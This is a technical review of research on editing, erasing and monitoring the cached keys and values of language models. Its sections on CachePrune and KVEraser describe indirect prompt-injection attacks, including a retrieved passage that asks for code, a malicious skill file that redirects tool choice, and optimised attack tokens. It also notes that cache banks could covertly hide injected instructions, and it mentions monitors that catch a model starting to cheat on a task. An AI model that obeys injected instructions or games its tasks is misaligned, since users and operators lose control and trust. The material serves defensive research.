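| 1.5 | 1.60 | 100% | 2.47 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 100% | 2.33 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 1.93 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 27% | 1.33 | 93% |
| Text in the prompt instead | 3.67 | | 3.80 | |

In both models, the shift at its best strength achieved about 43% of the improvement that text in the prompt gave. Qwen breaks down just past its best strength, so an operator has little room for error. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a separate experiment at the same strengths gave scores of only 1.27 for Qwen and 1.87 for Llama.

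Shifting the middle third of the layers produced most of the effect. In Qwen, shifting only those 12 of 36 layers gave the full score of 1.93. Shifting the first third gave 1.20, and the last third gave 0.67, barely above the unsteered 0.60. In Llama, shifting only the middle layers kept 80% of the gain, and shifting either of the other thirds alone had no benefit. Persona transplants in Llama-3.1-8B also worked best in the middle layers, so the advantage of editing there is the most consistent finding about where to edit.

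Pustovit built a second shift, for well-documented code. It was almost at right angles to the first, and applying both together did not break the output. Shifts at right angles can still have overlapping effects, though. In Llama, the shift for defensive code gave a documentation score of 3.80, higher than the 3.53 from the documentation shift.

Steering can damage a model's use of facts well before its output stops making sense. Pustovit gave Qwen3-8B a cache containing relevant paragraphs for 200 questions and shifted the cached values towards a formal style. At a strength of 0.7, a formality score rose from 0.20 to 0.24 and accuracy barely changed, from 72.5% without the shift to 73%. Accuracy fell to 67% at a strength of 1 and to 40.5% at 2, the best strength for the coding tasks. Putting both the facts and the style instruction in the prompt was better on both measures, with 77.5% accuracy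 and a formality score of 0.26.

Scaling a value is simpler than shifting it. V-Steer, a method from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), multiplies chosen tokens' cached values by a factor m once, after prefill:

```
Σ aⱼ (mⱼ vⱼ) = Σ (aⱼ mⱼ) vⱼ
```

The left side scales the values and the right side scales the attention weights, so the two edits give the same output. In the three-token example from the first section, doubling the first value raises its effective weight from 0.665 to 1.33 and leaves the other two weights unchanged. Changing the weights directly would require the server to build the full table of attention weights at every step, which fast attention software avoids. Scaling the values doesn't require this table, but it can only strengthen or weaken a token's existing contribution, whereas a shift can add content that the token never had.

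### Whether rotation explains the damage from keys

Pustovit attributes the failure of key arithmetic to RoPE, which rotates keys by position and leaves values alone. This is right when the subtracted keys come from different positions. If both tokens are at position p, the rotation factors out:

```
Rₚ k_good − Rₚ k_bad = Rₚ (k_good − k_bad)
```

Adding this difference to another key at position p causes no rotation mismatch. But if the same key appears at two positions three tokens apart, subtracting one copy from the other should give zero, and it doesn't. In the fastest-turning pair of numbers, which rotates by one radian per token, the result is a vector almost twice as long as the pair itself (2 sin 1.5 = 1.995). The shift then contains a large component that reflects only the tokens' positions.

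Misaligned positions do not always cause problems. In Belitsky and colleagues' prompts, examples with reasoning are longer than examples without it, so the last tokens of the two examples in a pair are generally at different positions. Varying the key strength from 0 to 0.4 still made little difference to accuracy, and the best result came at 0.3. These shifts were small and affected only one token, while Pustovit used a strength of 1.

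Shifting keys is also riskier than shifting values because the softmax exponentiates attention scores. A key shift that adds 3 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to every other token by e³, or about 20. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that steering vectors that altered queries drew attention away from important tokens. Preventing this reduced the damage to other abilities by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. Queries and keys enter the same dot product, so shifted keys could do similar harm even in a model without rotation.

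Values may also carry more of what steering is meant to change. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces the effect of refusal vectors in the residual stream mainly to attention values, feed-forward networks and the output layer. The persona experiment of Sun and colleagues is consistent with this. In the middle layers, the values from the nurse's and the graduate's runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.11, compared with about 0.62 for the keys. That comparison comes from a single recorded run, and the keys may look alike because all keys share a large common component.

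Rotation is therefore at best part of the explanation. Pustovit's 27% comes from shifting keys and values together, and he reports no test with keys alone. Shifting only the keys, before they are rotated, would separate the effect of misaligned positions from that of redirected attention.

### Adding entries instead of shifting them

Shifting a cached entry can have the same effect as adding a prompt token, but only for some queries. Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that changing one existing token's vector can give an attention head the exact output it would have had with another token in the prompt. The proof holds the rest of the context fixed and assumes that some change to the vector alters the key's match with the query without altering the value. This assumption is easy to meet in the cache, where an experimenter can edit keys and values separately.

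Merging two cached tokens into one entry can preserve the output for one query but give the wrong output for another. For example, two tokens might have values of 1 and 0, and a query might score them 2 and 1. The exponentials of those scores are 7.389 and 2.718, so a single entry with the combined weight of 10.107 and a value of 0.731 gives that query the same output. A second query that scores the original tokens 1 and 2 should get 0.269 from the pair, but the merged entry still contributes 0.731. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, Zhu and Zhu found that this kind of error generally grew as the prompt got longer. This makes a detailed instruction hard to compress into one shift.

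*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds whole entries, so different queries can still pick out different parts of the instruction. The method places a description such as "You are a warm, caring assistant" in short templates and runs it through the model. At selected layers, it stores the keys and values of the description's tokens as a "bank" outside the conversation's own cache. It saves the keys before rotation and compares them with unrotated queries, so every bank entry behaves as if it were at the position of the token attending to it, however long the conversation gets.

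Only some attention heads can read the bank. A calibration step measures how closely each head's queries match the bank's keys and keeps the heads and layers with the best match. If there is also a bank for the opposite behaviour, the step measures the match relative to that bank's keys. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Liu and colleagues typically use 5 of the 48 layers. They report no comparison with the same number of other heads and layers, so the value of this selection is unknown.

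A selected head first computes attention separately within the conversation and within each bank. It then decides how much weight each of them gets:

```
within a bank:    aₘ = exp(sₘ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ)              u = Σₘ aₘ vₘ

between banks:    β = log( (1/M) Σₘ exp(sₘ) ) + c        π = softmax(β)

head output:      o = Σ_b π_b u_b
```

Here sₘ is the score of entry m, M is the number of entries in the bank, and c is an adjustable bonus. The conversation counts as one more bank. If c were zero and there were no division by M, this would be ordinary attention over all the entries together. Dividing by M stops a long conversation from outweighing a short bank just because it has more entries.

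An invented example shows how much this changes. A bank has 10 entries with a score of 1, and every token in the conversation has a score of 0:

| Length of conversation | Bank's share in ordinary attention | Bank's share after dividing by M |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 21.4% | 73.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.6% | 73.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.3% | 73.1% |

This makes the bank persistent, but it can also make the bank outweigh the conversation. Suppose one token in the conversation is highly relevant and has a score of 8. The bank's share of the weight is then 41% in a 1,000-token conversation and 68% in a 10,000-token one, because irrelevant text lowers the conversation's average. To save computation, the Qwen3 version fixes the conversation's β at 0 instead of calculating it, so a relevant passage cannot reduce the bank's share.

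### Where added entries beat prompting and where they do not

Liu and colleagues compared Memory Inception with an instruction in the prompt and with activation steering. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | Prompt | Activation steering | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
| Personality questionnaire, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |
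| Change of style in a dialogue, Qwen3 | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.816 |
| Judged quality of that dialogue, Qwen3 | 8.54 | 8.44 | 7.75 |
| Change of style in a dialogue, Llama | 1.178 | 1.554 | 1.516 |
| Judged quality of that dialogue, Llama | 7.58 | 7.34 | 7.00 |
| PHYSICS (university problems), Qwen3 | 75.4% | | 76.9% |
| HARDMath (applied mathematics), Qwen3 | 67.3% | | 63.8% |

The questionnaire score is the shift in the intended trait minus the average change in the other four. Memory Inception beat activation steering in both models, and it beat prompting on some results and lost to it on others. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger model, prompting was better on every overall personality score.

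In the dialogue test, the model must switch style partway through, for instance from dismissive to anxious, and GPT-4o-mini judges how far the new style outweighs the old. Memory Inception has an advantage because Liu and colleagues updated its bank at the switch but left the prompt unchanged. They also tried replacing the prompt. A plain average of their 18 combinations of style change and dialogue length on Qwen3 gives 0.84 for the replaced prompt, 0.81 for activation steering, 0.75 for Memory Inception and 0.39 for the unchanged prompt. This order differs from the order in their summary, so Memory Inception's lead over activation steering is doubtful.

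The loss of quality is clearer. When Qwen3 switched from dismissive to anxious in 24-turn dialogues, Memory Inception's responses scored 3.98 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.42 for activation steering and 8.52 for the unchanged prompt. Replacing the prompt produced a stronger switch than Memory Inception and still scored 6.99, so the low score is probably not just because an anxious assistant seems less useful. The fixed weighting in the Qwen3 version may be partly responsible, since it limits how much weight the selected heads can give to the user's actual request, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

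For the science tests, the banks held problem-solving advice that another model had extracted from a few examples. Memory Inception led in 10 of 12 combinations of physics subject and reasoning mode, by an average of 1.5 points over prompting. On HARDMath, it did worse than prompting overall, although Liu and colleagues state the opposite in their abstract. It did better on differential equations (14 points out of 54, against 11) but much worse on one group of integrals (22 out of 30, against 29), where the model without advice got 25. The researchers did not record whether the prompt and the bank contained exactly the same advice in each HARDMath run.

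To test persistence, Liu and colleagues filled the context with up to 24,000 tokens of text in the opposite style. On Qwen3, the judge's rating for an anxious style stayed at 6.2 to 6.3 with Memory Inception and fell from 5.6 to 4.9 with a prompt. For a dismissive style, Memory Inception weakened from 2.35 to 1.68, while the prompt lost all effect. Prompting did not decline in the same way on Llama, where the rating for a dismissive style rose from 7.6 to 8.5 with the prompt and stayed near 4 with Memory Inception.

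In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a bank entry takes 10 KiB and a prompt token takes 96 KiB, because the bank entry covers only 5 layers. The largest measured dialogue bank, with 912 entries, needs as much memory as 95 prompt tokens. Liu and colleagues estimate that banks use 6 to 118 times less memory than prompting, depending on the task. In a timing run on HARDMath, Memory Inception generated 51.4 tokens per second and prompting generated 46.4, but the prompted model wrote shorter answers and finished in 13.3 hours, compared with 16.4 for Memory Inception.

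Entries added to the cache do not appear in the visible conversation. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could use them to change a model's behaviour covertly or to hide injected instructions, and they recommend disclosure and audit logs. The same techniques can also defend a model, for example by masking cached features of an injected instruction.

### Whether residual steering leaves a trace

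Cache steering persists because the edited entries stay in the cache. Evidence on whether the effects of ordinary activation steering persist seems contradictory. Sun and colleagues found that the model cancelled each injection almost completely by the next token. But they also cite *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) on cache contamination, a failure in which later steps reuse the altered entries left by steered tokens, making long dialogues less coherent.

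Sun and colleagues injected a correction towards the anxious graduate at layer 24 or 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, at every generated token. They compared the size of the injection with the change from one token to the next:

```
f = injection at token t
r = h(t+1, before injection) − h(t, after injection)

reset ratio = |r| / |f|
```

A ratio near 0 would mean that the next token keeps the injected shift. With the stronger injections, the ratio was 0.98 to 1.00 and r pointed almost opposite to the target. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force in the model.

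The order of computation gives a simpler explanation. An injection at layer 28 changes the token's cached keys and values only near the top of the model. The next token's vector arrives at layer 28 having read only the caches below, which the injection never touched. Apart from the choice of word, then, the next token starts without the injected shift, and there is nothing for the model to restore. If h(t) is the vector before injection, the definition becomes:

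```
r = [h(t+1) − h(t)] − f
```

When f is much larger than the normal difference between neighbouring tokens, r is close to −f and the ratio is close to 1. The weakest injection, with a size of 4.0, had a ratio of 1.64, which is what a normal difference of about 5.2 at right angles to the injection would produce. The same difference would give a ratio of 1.01 for the strongest injection, with a size of 35.5, and Sun and colleagues measured 0.98. The ratio also stayed near 1 when they hid most or all of the conversation from the model, as it should if the measurement does not depend on memory.

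The reset ratio therefore shows that injections do not add up at the layer where they enter, but it does not test for contamination, which happens in the layers above. The effect of contamination probably depends on which layer is steered. Steering at layer 28 alters cached entries only in the last three or four layers, where Pustovit's shifts had no effect and a persona transplant led to repetition. Steering at layer 10 would alter the entries of about 20 layers, including the middle ones that carry style and persona most effectively.

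Steering can also work without accumulating, because every token gets a new injection. In a small trial, Sun and colleagues injected a constant vector at layer 28 and recorded one short sample per setting. The text was fluent and in the graduate's voice at a strength of 2, but repeated endlessly at 4.

The number of steered tokens should matter too. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers Qwen3-1.7B at layer 20 of 28, only at paragraph breaks, to stop the model from rechecking its work. This shortens its answers on GSM8K by 45.8% and lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. Few tokens receive the vector, and it alters their cached entries only in the layers above, so it probably leaves little in the cache. When every reply token in a long dialogue receives the vector, steered entries make up much more of the cache.

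Steering a single token can still have a lasting effect if it is done at the right moment. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This often gave most of the control of steering every token, and did less harm to other abilities. It also influenced whether the model, after a long stretch of reasoning, put its final answer in a box or in plain text.

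Zhu and Zhu could not tell whether the altered cache entries or the generated words sustained the effect. In one of their examples the steered model opens with "Sorry", and that word alone makes a refusal likely. An experimenter could test this by keeping the generated words but recomputing the cache entries for both the prompt and those words without the steering vector. If the behaviour continues, the words are enough to sustain it. The behaviour may also persist when an operator turns steering off mid-conversation, because recomputing the cache removes the altered entries but leaves everything the steered model has already written.

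## Removing unwanted content and instructions from a cached prompt

An operator may want to remove something from a cache, for example when a web page the assistant has read turns out to contain a hidden instruction, a wrong fact or someone's private data. By then the model has computed entries for everything after the bad passage, and those entries carry traces of it.

The exact way to remove a passage is to delete it from the text, keep the cached entries before it and recompute every entry after it. This produces the cache the model would have built if the passage had never been there. The amount of computation depends on how much text follows the passage. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens and an unwanted passage of 100 tokens starts after the first 2,000, the model must reprocess the 7,900 tokens that follow it, and each attention head must compute about 47 million attention scores. Processing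 only 100 tokens after the first 2,000 would take about 205,000 scores per head.

Three methods from 2026 avoid most of this work. *CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) switches off cached features that lead a model to follow instructions in text it should treat only as data. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cache entries of an unwanted passage with learned ones. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deletes cache entries when a model starts repeating itself.

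| Method | What the operator must know | What changes | Cost at run time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The exact passage | Every entry after it | Processing all later text again | Anything the later text repeats from the passage |
| CachePrune | Where the untrusted text begins and ends | About 0.5% of the features of each untrusted token | Almost none | The injected text, as data |
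| KVEraser | The exact passage | Only the passage's own entries | Processing the passage once more | Traces in all later entries |
| LoopGuard | Nothing about the prompt | Much of the cache, once a loop has started | Simple statistics on recent output | The repeated text in the reply |

Exact removal can also delete information the model still needs. Zhou and colleagues tested histories in which one record gives a duration of 12 hours and a later one changes the number to 18, with the instruction "use the earlier unit". When they deleted the first record and recomputed the cache, Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer in 3 of 60 cases. It gave a complete answer in 36 cases when they hid the record but kept the later cache entries, and in all 60 when they hid only the old number.

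### Making a model treat retrieved text as data

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model is supposed to use only as information. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the user asks who assigns tasks to the UN's climate panel (the IPCC), and the retrieved passage contains a request for Python code. The attack succeeds if the model writes the code.

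CachePrune works on individual features, where a feature is one number in the key or value at one layer. Llama3-8B has 65,536 of them per token (1,024 in the key and 1,024 in the value, in each of 32 layers). Wang and colleagues look for the features that push the model towards the injected task. They take eight prompts with injections and obtain two replies to each, a clean one that answers the user and a poisoned one that answers the attacker. They then compute:

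```
L = p(first token of poisoned reply) − p(first token of clean reply)

score at token t:      aᵢₜ = hᵢₜ × ∂L/∂hᵢₜ
score of feature i:    aᵢ  = max over t of aᵢₜ

masked feature:        hᵢₜ × (1 − α)
```

Here hᵢₜ is the activation of feature i at token t, and L is averaged over the eight prompts. Multiplying the activation by its gradient estimates how much L would fall if the feature were set to zero. With an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03, L would fall by about 0.06. A feature gets a low score if its activation is large but does not affect the choice, or if it is influential but already near zero.

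Taking the maximum over tokens suits injections because they usually cover only a small part of the text. If a feature scores 0.06 at one token and 0 at 199 others, its average is 0.0003, but its maximum is 0.06.

Some of the highest-scoring features may also help the model answer the user, so Wang and colleagues score each feature separately for the poisoned and the clean reply. They then divide each score by the total over all features for that reply, which gives the feature's share. A feature is a candidate for masking only if its poisoned share is clearly larger than its clean share (more than three times as large when both are positive). They mask the highest-scoring candidates, up to 0.5% of all features (about 328 in Llama3-8B).

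Using only the first token of each reply works because that token often determines which task the model will do. When Wang and colleagues used the full replies instead, the attack success rate on one test was 14.8%, compared with 7.4% using only the first token.

The server applies the finished mask to every token of the untrusted text while processing it. When the model later processes a question, it reads only masked entries, so no later entries are stale. Several questions can share the same masked cache.

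| Model and test | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CachePrune | Quality without attack, no defence | Quality without attack, CachePrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SQuAD | 27.9% | 7.4% | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| Llama3-8B, HotpotQA | 69.0% | 15.2% | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 14.5% | 2.0% | 3.32* | 3.32* |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 9.0% | 0.7% | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 25.6% | 5.5% | 14.1 | 14.4 |
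| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.88* | 3.90* |
| Phi-3.5-mini, SQuAD | 10.2% | 0.7% | 26.0 | 26.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HotpotQA | 21.7% | 1.8% | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, WildChat | 3.3% | 1.9% | 3.78* | 3.60* |

SQuAD and HotpotQA are question-answering tests, scored by word overlap with a short reference answer. The scores are low partly because the models reply in full sentences. In WildChat, the model must summarise a dialogue without answering the questions in it. The starred figures are a judge model's ratings of the summaries, from 1 to 5.

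CachePrune reduced attack success in all nine cases with little loss of quality. Its advantage over the best change to the prompt is smaller. Replacing every space in the untrusted text with a special character cut attack success on HotpotQA to 6.3% for Mistral and 3.2% for Phi, not far from CachePrune's figures. For Llama, the same change cut attack success only to 26.2%.

The strength α sets how much of each selected feature the mask removes. At 1 the feature becomes zero, and at 1.5 it changes sign and shrinks to half its size. On SQuAD with Llama3-8B:

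| Mask strength α | Attack success | Quality without attack | Quality under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.5% | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.8% | 28.3 | 21.3 |
| 1.0 | 7.4% | 28.7 | 22.8 |
| 1.5 | 6.4% | 26.7 | 20.2 |

Masking more features helped more than masking the same features more strongly. With 5% of features masked, attack success fell to 0.8% and quality without an attack was still 27.5. Masking at 5% needed the exclusion rule, because quality fell to 6.5 without it. At 0.5%, the rule made little difference.

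Most of the masked features lie in the middle layers, and more belong to keys than to values. Wang and colleagues infer that the mask mainly changes how later tokens attend to the untrusted text and largely preserves its content. This is plausible, but they did not test masks on keys and values separately.

A mask learned from one kind of attack gives partial protection against another. Injected text requests succeeded 45.2% of the time with no defence, 9.2% with a mask learned from text requests and 16.9% with one learned from coding requests. Wang and colleagues also let an attacker optimise ten extra tokens against each defence. On SQuAD, this raised attack success against undefended Llama3-8B from 27.9% to 97.9%, but with CachePrune it rose only from 7.4% to 7.7%. That is encouraging, though the attacker optimised the tokens only for their effect on the first token of the reply, which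 Wang and colleagues also used to build the mask. On the other two models, the optimisation barely helped even without a defence, so it was a weak test.

The server needs the start and end positions of the untrusted text. These are easy to get when an application inserts search results into a fixed template, but harder when a user pastes an email and a request into the same message, or when an agent loads a file whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Unlike recomputation and KVEraser, this method does not require the operator to know which sentence is malicious, or whether there is one at all.

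### Replacing the entries of a known passage

KVEraser assumes that something else, perhaps a detector that reads the cache, has already located the passage. It leaves the entries before and after the passage alone and puts new keys and values in its place:

```
original:   before | passage      | after
edited:     before | replacement  | after
```

The replacement is as long as the original passage, so no other token changes position. The model produces the replacement by processing the passage again with a small adapter switched on, using the cached text that precedes the passage. The adapter has about 0.6% as many parameters as the model, and the server switches it off before the model answers.

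Training adjusts the adapter so that the model, with its own weights frozen, gives the same answer from the edited cache as it would if the passage had never been in the prompt. Li and colleagues first trained the adapter on 80,000 Wikipedia documents with a foreign passage inserted. The model had to quote the text next to a given phrase. Some questions required it to skip over the inserted passage, while others asked about an unaffected part of the document, which made the adapter less likely to simply damage the cache around the edit. They then trained the adapter on about 11,500 task-specific examples. Training took less than a day and a half on two A100 processors, and each model needs its own adapter.

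In a controlled test, KVEraser had to erase the earlier of two sentences in a long text that gave different numbers for the same key. It gave the right output almost every time in Qwen3-8B and every time in Llama-3.1-8B, at lengths from 1K to 32K tokens. In Llama, deleting the sentence's cache entries and shifting the rest into place gave the right output at most 3% of the time, and recomputing the 15% of later tokens closest to the deletion did so 22% to 31% of the time. Mao and colleagues tested a local repair after changing a fact. It needs no training and runs 13 to 21 times faster than a full prefill, but it also works poorly when the text that depends on the fact is far away.

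The harder tests used question sets and tools that Li and colleagues had kept out of training. In the document questions, the passage was a misleading piece of Wikipedia text. In the tool test, it was a malicious skill file (a set of instructions that an agent loads) directing the model to a wrong tool. These are the errors of Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Wrong answers out of 822 | Of these, based on the erased passage | Wrong tools out of 100 | Of these, the attacker's choice |
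|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 625 | 388 | 38 | 38 |
| Delete its entries and shift the rest | 329 | 168 | 72 | 53 |
| Recompute 15% of later tokens, next to the passage | 165 | 60 | 58 | 44 |
| Recompute 15% of later tokens, next to the question | 325 | 168 | 45 | 36 |
| KVEraser | 94 | 46 | 14 | 14 |

Full recomputation did better than KVEraser in every test. Li and colleagues selected questions that the model could answer without the passage, so full recomputation should score close to 100%, and in Llama it scored exactly 100%. On the three question sets, KVEraser scored 85% to 91% in Qwen and 89.5% to 94.2% in Llama.

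In return, the method is much faster than full recomputation, which took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the document questions and 10.7 times as long on tool selection. The advantage grows with the amount of later text. In the controlled test with Llama, the method took 17.7 seconds in total at 1K tokens and full recomputation took 20.7. At 32K tokens, they took 31.9 and 663.8 seconds, respectively. These times include generating the answer but not the original prefill.

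Accuracy fell slightly, from 80.4% for 100-token passages, the longest in that adapter's training data, to 77.8% for 1,000-token passages. Li and colleagues did not test erasing several separate passages from one prompt, which a long-running agent would probably need to do.

### Why a correct answer does not prove the information is gone

Li and colleagues aim for functional erasure, in which the model behaves as if it had never read the passage. Exact erasure requires the cache to match one computed without the passage. KVEraser cannot meet that standard because it leaves every entry after the passage unchanged.

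Suppose that for one question, the stale later entries raise a head's output by 0.3. The replacement entries can cancel this by adding −0.3. For a different question, the head distributes its attention differently and needs a different correction. Training teaches the adapter to produce entries that work for many questions, but nothing guarantees the right correction for a question unlike those in its training data. The 14 wrong tool choices are examples of this failure, since each time the model followed an instruction that the operator had tried to erase.

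Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence that later entries keep removed content. In their tests, models could still answer most questions about an old record that they could no longer attend to. Deleting the record's entries from the cache and moving the later ones up to close the gap changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. *Leyline* (2026) offers this kind of splice as an operation for model servers. The operation corrects the positions of later entries but keeps their contents, which were computed from the original text.

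Information may remain readable in the cache even when the model no longer uses it, as the experiment with boxes and their contents showed. Someone with access to the server's memory could ignore KVEraser's replacement and train a probe on the later entries to recover the erased text. Li and colleagues did not test this, so their results do not show how much a probe would find.

How much this matters depends on why the content is being removed. For a misleading search result, the operator may accept occasional failures to save time. If a user has asked the operator to delete personal data, only recomputation removes it from the cache, and the operator must also remove any replies that repeat it. For malicious instructions, 14 failures in 100 is a lot, because an attacker can keep trying.

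A different architecture can make exact deletion fast. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) presents models trained to encode each block of text without access to any other block. The model combines information across blocks only when it reads them to predict the next token. Deleting a block's entries therefore leaves the same memory as if the model had never encoded that block. With 512 blocks in memory, deleting one and continuing was 8.5 times faster than recomputing the later text.

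This requires training a new model, and the largest one had 1.5 billion parameters. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher than that of a matched transformer with the same older type of position encoding. A transformer with RoPE did 7.4% to 8.5% better than the new design. Adding RoPE to the design closed 29% to 59% of that gap.

### Breaking a repetition loop

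The unwanted content can also be the model's own output. Xu and colleagues asked small models to list the people, places and organisations in a news transcript. In one run, a model kept adding "U.S. Air Force Academy". Each repetition adds almost identical keys and values to the cache. Because RoPE makes attention scores depend on distance, the query at the same point in the next repetition produces almost the same scores, and the model picks the same token again.

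LoopGuard watches the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- A standard compression program shrinks the text to less than 12% of its size.
- The model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for at least six tokens in a row.

It acts if at least two signs are present and a further check shows that new text has stalled or that the ending is repeating. It never acts in the first 64 tokens or within 32 tokens of its last intervention. Detection uses the model's output and probabilities, so it doesn't require reading the cache.

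When LoopGuard intervenes, it cuts the cache to at most 1,024 tokens. It keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some recent tokens from outside the repeated stretch. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps fewer recent tokens.

Xu and colleagues built two sets of prompts that provoke loops. One asks for the list of names, and the other tells the model to interpret a story, correct itself, expand and repeat. Generation stopped at 2,500 tokens:

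| Task and model | Loops, full cache | Loops, LoopGuard | Average length, full cache | Average length, LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of names, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% | 2,495 | 1,326 |
| List of names, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% | 2,498 | 1,382 |
| Repeated interpretation, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% | 2,379 | 1,412 |
| Repeated interpretation, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% | 2,479 | 1,457 |

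The timing of the pruning made a large difference. Pruning throughout generation left 79.8% of runs in loops, and pruning on the confidence signal alone left 35.4%. The full trigger left 1.3% and used fewer interventions than either, though a single cut was rarely enough and runs averaged 4.8.

These loop rates overstate how well the problem is solved. The benchmark counts a run as a loop only if it reaches nearly the full length and falls below the same diversity and compression thresholds that LoopGuard monitors. Any run that stops early therefore passes, whatever it contains. Xu and colleagues did not check whether the lists of names were correct, and the second task tells the model to keep repeating.

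The cut also removes much of the prompt. Prompts average 3,853 tokens in the first task and 5,376 in the second, so a limit of 1,024 discards the entries for at least 73% of an average prompt in the first task and 81% in the second. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored 53.6, compared with 50.5 for the full cache. But a short answer would rarely trigger an intervention, so this test provides little evidence about what a model loses after one.

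A server can remove a loop exactly by dropping every cache entry from the first repetition onwards. It doesn't have to recompute anything, because earlier entries never depend on later tokens. But these tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token, so the model would then write the same loop again. To prevent that, something else has to change, and LoopGuard changes what the model can read. Random sampling or a penalty on repeated tokens might also break the loop while leaving the prompt intact, but Xu and colleagues compared LoopGuard only with other ways of managing the cache.

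## Reading the cache to monitor a running model

KVEraser can erase a passage only after something else has found it, which a monitor that reads the cache could do. The cached keys and values are already in memory, so the monitor need not run a second model over the text, and they may hold information that the text lacks. However, much of the evidence about such monitors comes from probes on the residual stream and only partly applies to cached keys and values.

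### Three moments to read the cache

A server could run a monitor when prefill ends, whenever the model appends an entry during decoding, or when it loads a stored block for a new request. The main cost is memory traffic, meaning the data that the processor has to fetch. These are the amounts for Qwen3-8B with 32,768 tokens of context and blocks of 16 tokens:

| Moment | What a monitor could catch | All keys and values | One layer's values |
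|---|---|---|---|
| After prefill | A harmful request, a jailbreak (a prompt built to get past a model's refusals) or an injected instruction, before the model replies | 4.5 GiB, once | 64 MiB, once |
| At each new token | A change during the reply, such as the model starting to cheat on a task | 144 KiB per token | 2 KiB per token |
| On loading a stored block | Entries that do not match their text, or content that an older monitor missed | 2.25 MiB per block | 32 KiB per block |

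A full scan after prefill reads the entire 4.5 GiB cache once, which is as much of the cache as the model reads to generate one token. Reading only the last prompt token fetches far less data, but the monitor then depends on the model having carried the relevant information forward to that token. Scanning every token can also show where a suspicious passage begins, which an operator needs to know before removing it.

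During decoding, the monitor can score each entry once and keep a running maximum or average, because ordinary generation never changes old entries. Rescanning the whole cache at every step would double the cache traffic. The model computes a token's entry only when it processes that token to predict the next one, so the monitor scores each token one step after the model has chosen it. To keep a flagged token from reaching the user, the server has to hold back its output by at least one token.

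When a server loads a stored block, it can reuse the block's earlier score, provided the monitor has not changed since. A fresh scan makes sense if the operator doubts that the entries match their text. Suppose an earlier request steered the model. Its entries cover the same tokens as normal ones, and so have the same hash unless the fingerprint also covers the steering. (Memory corruption calls for different checks.)

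### What a probe on values can detect

A value is a linear function of the normalised residual vector x, and a linear probe is a linear function of the value. Combining the two shows what the probe responds to:

```
v = W_v x

w·v + b = w·(W_v x) + b = (W_vᵀ w)·x + b
```

A probe on the value with weights w therefore gives exactly the same score as a probe on the normalised residual vector with weights W_vᵀ w. However, some probes on the residual vector have no equivalent on the value. In Qwen3-8B, the value has 1,024 numbers per layer and the residual vector has 4,096, so at least 3,072 dimensions of the residual vector have no effect on the value.

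In a toy example, a normalised residual vector has three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the value computed from it is (x₁, x₂ + x₃). A probe on the value can detect a property that the model encodes in x₁ or in the sum x₂ + x₃. It can't detect one encoded in x₂ − x₃, because the residual vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce the same value. A nonlinear probe can't detect it either, since it gets the same input in both cases.

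How much this matters depends on which directions W_v preserves. A random direction would have, on average, a quarter of its squared length in the 1,024 dimensions that can affect the value. But W_v is learned, not random, and each of the 36 layers has its own, so a property lost in one layer may survive in another. A fair test would be to train one probe on a layer's residual vectors and another on its values, using the same prompts.

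The restriction could also be an advantage. Anything a value probe detects is available to later tokens, whereas a residual probe may respond to something that affects only the current token's prediction. But the model does not necessarily use the information available to later tokens, as the experiment on boxes and their contents showed.

Residual vectors normally disappear once the model has processed a token, but the cache remains, so an operator can run a new probe on stored caches without running the model again.

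### Keys and their rotation

A probe on keys faces the complication that the model rotates each key by its position p:

```
w·k = w·(Rₚ W_k x) = (R₋ₚ w)·(W_k x)
```

Because the rotation depends on position, a probe with fixed weights in effect tests a different direction at each position. The fastest pair of numbers rotates by one radian per token. If a feature has the coordinates (1, 0) in that pair before rotation, a probe with weights (1, 0) scores it as 1 at position 0, −0.99 at position 3 and 0.96 at position 6, although the feature is the same each time.

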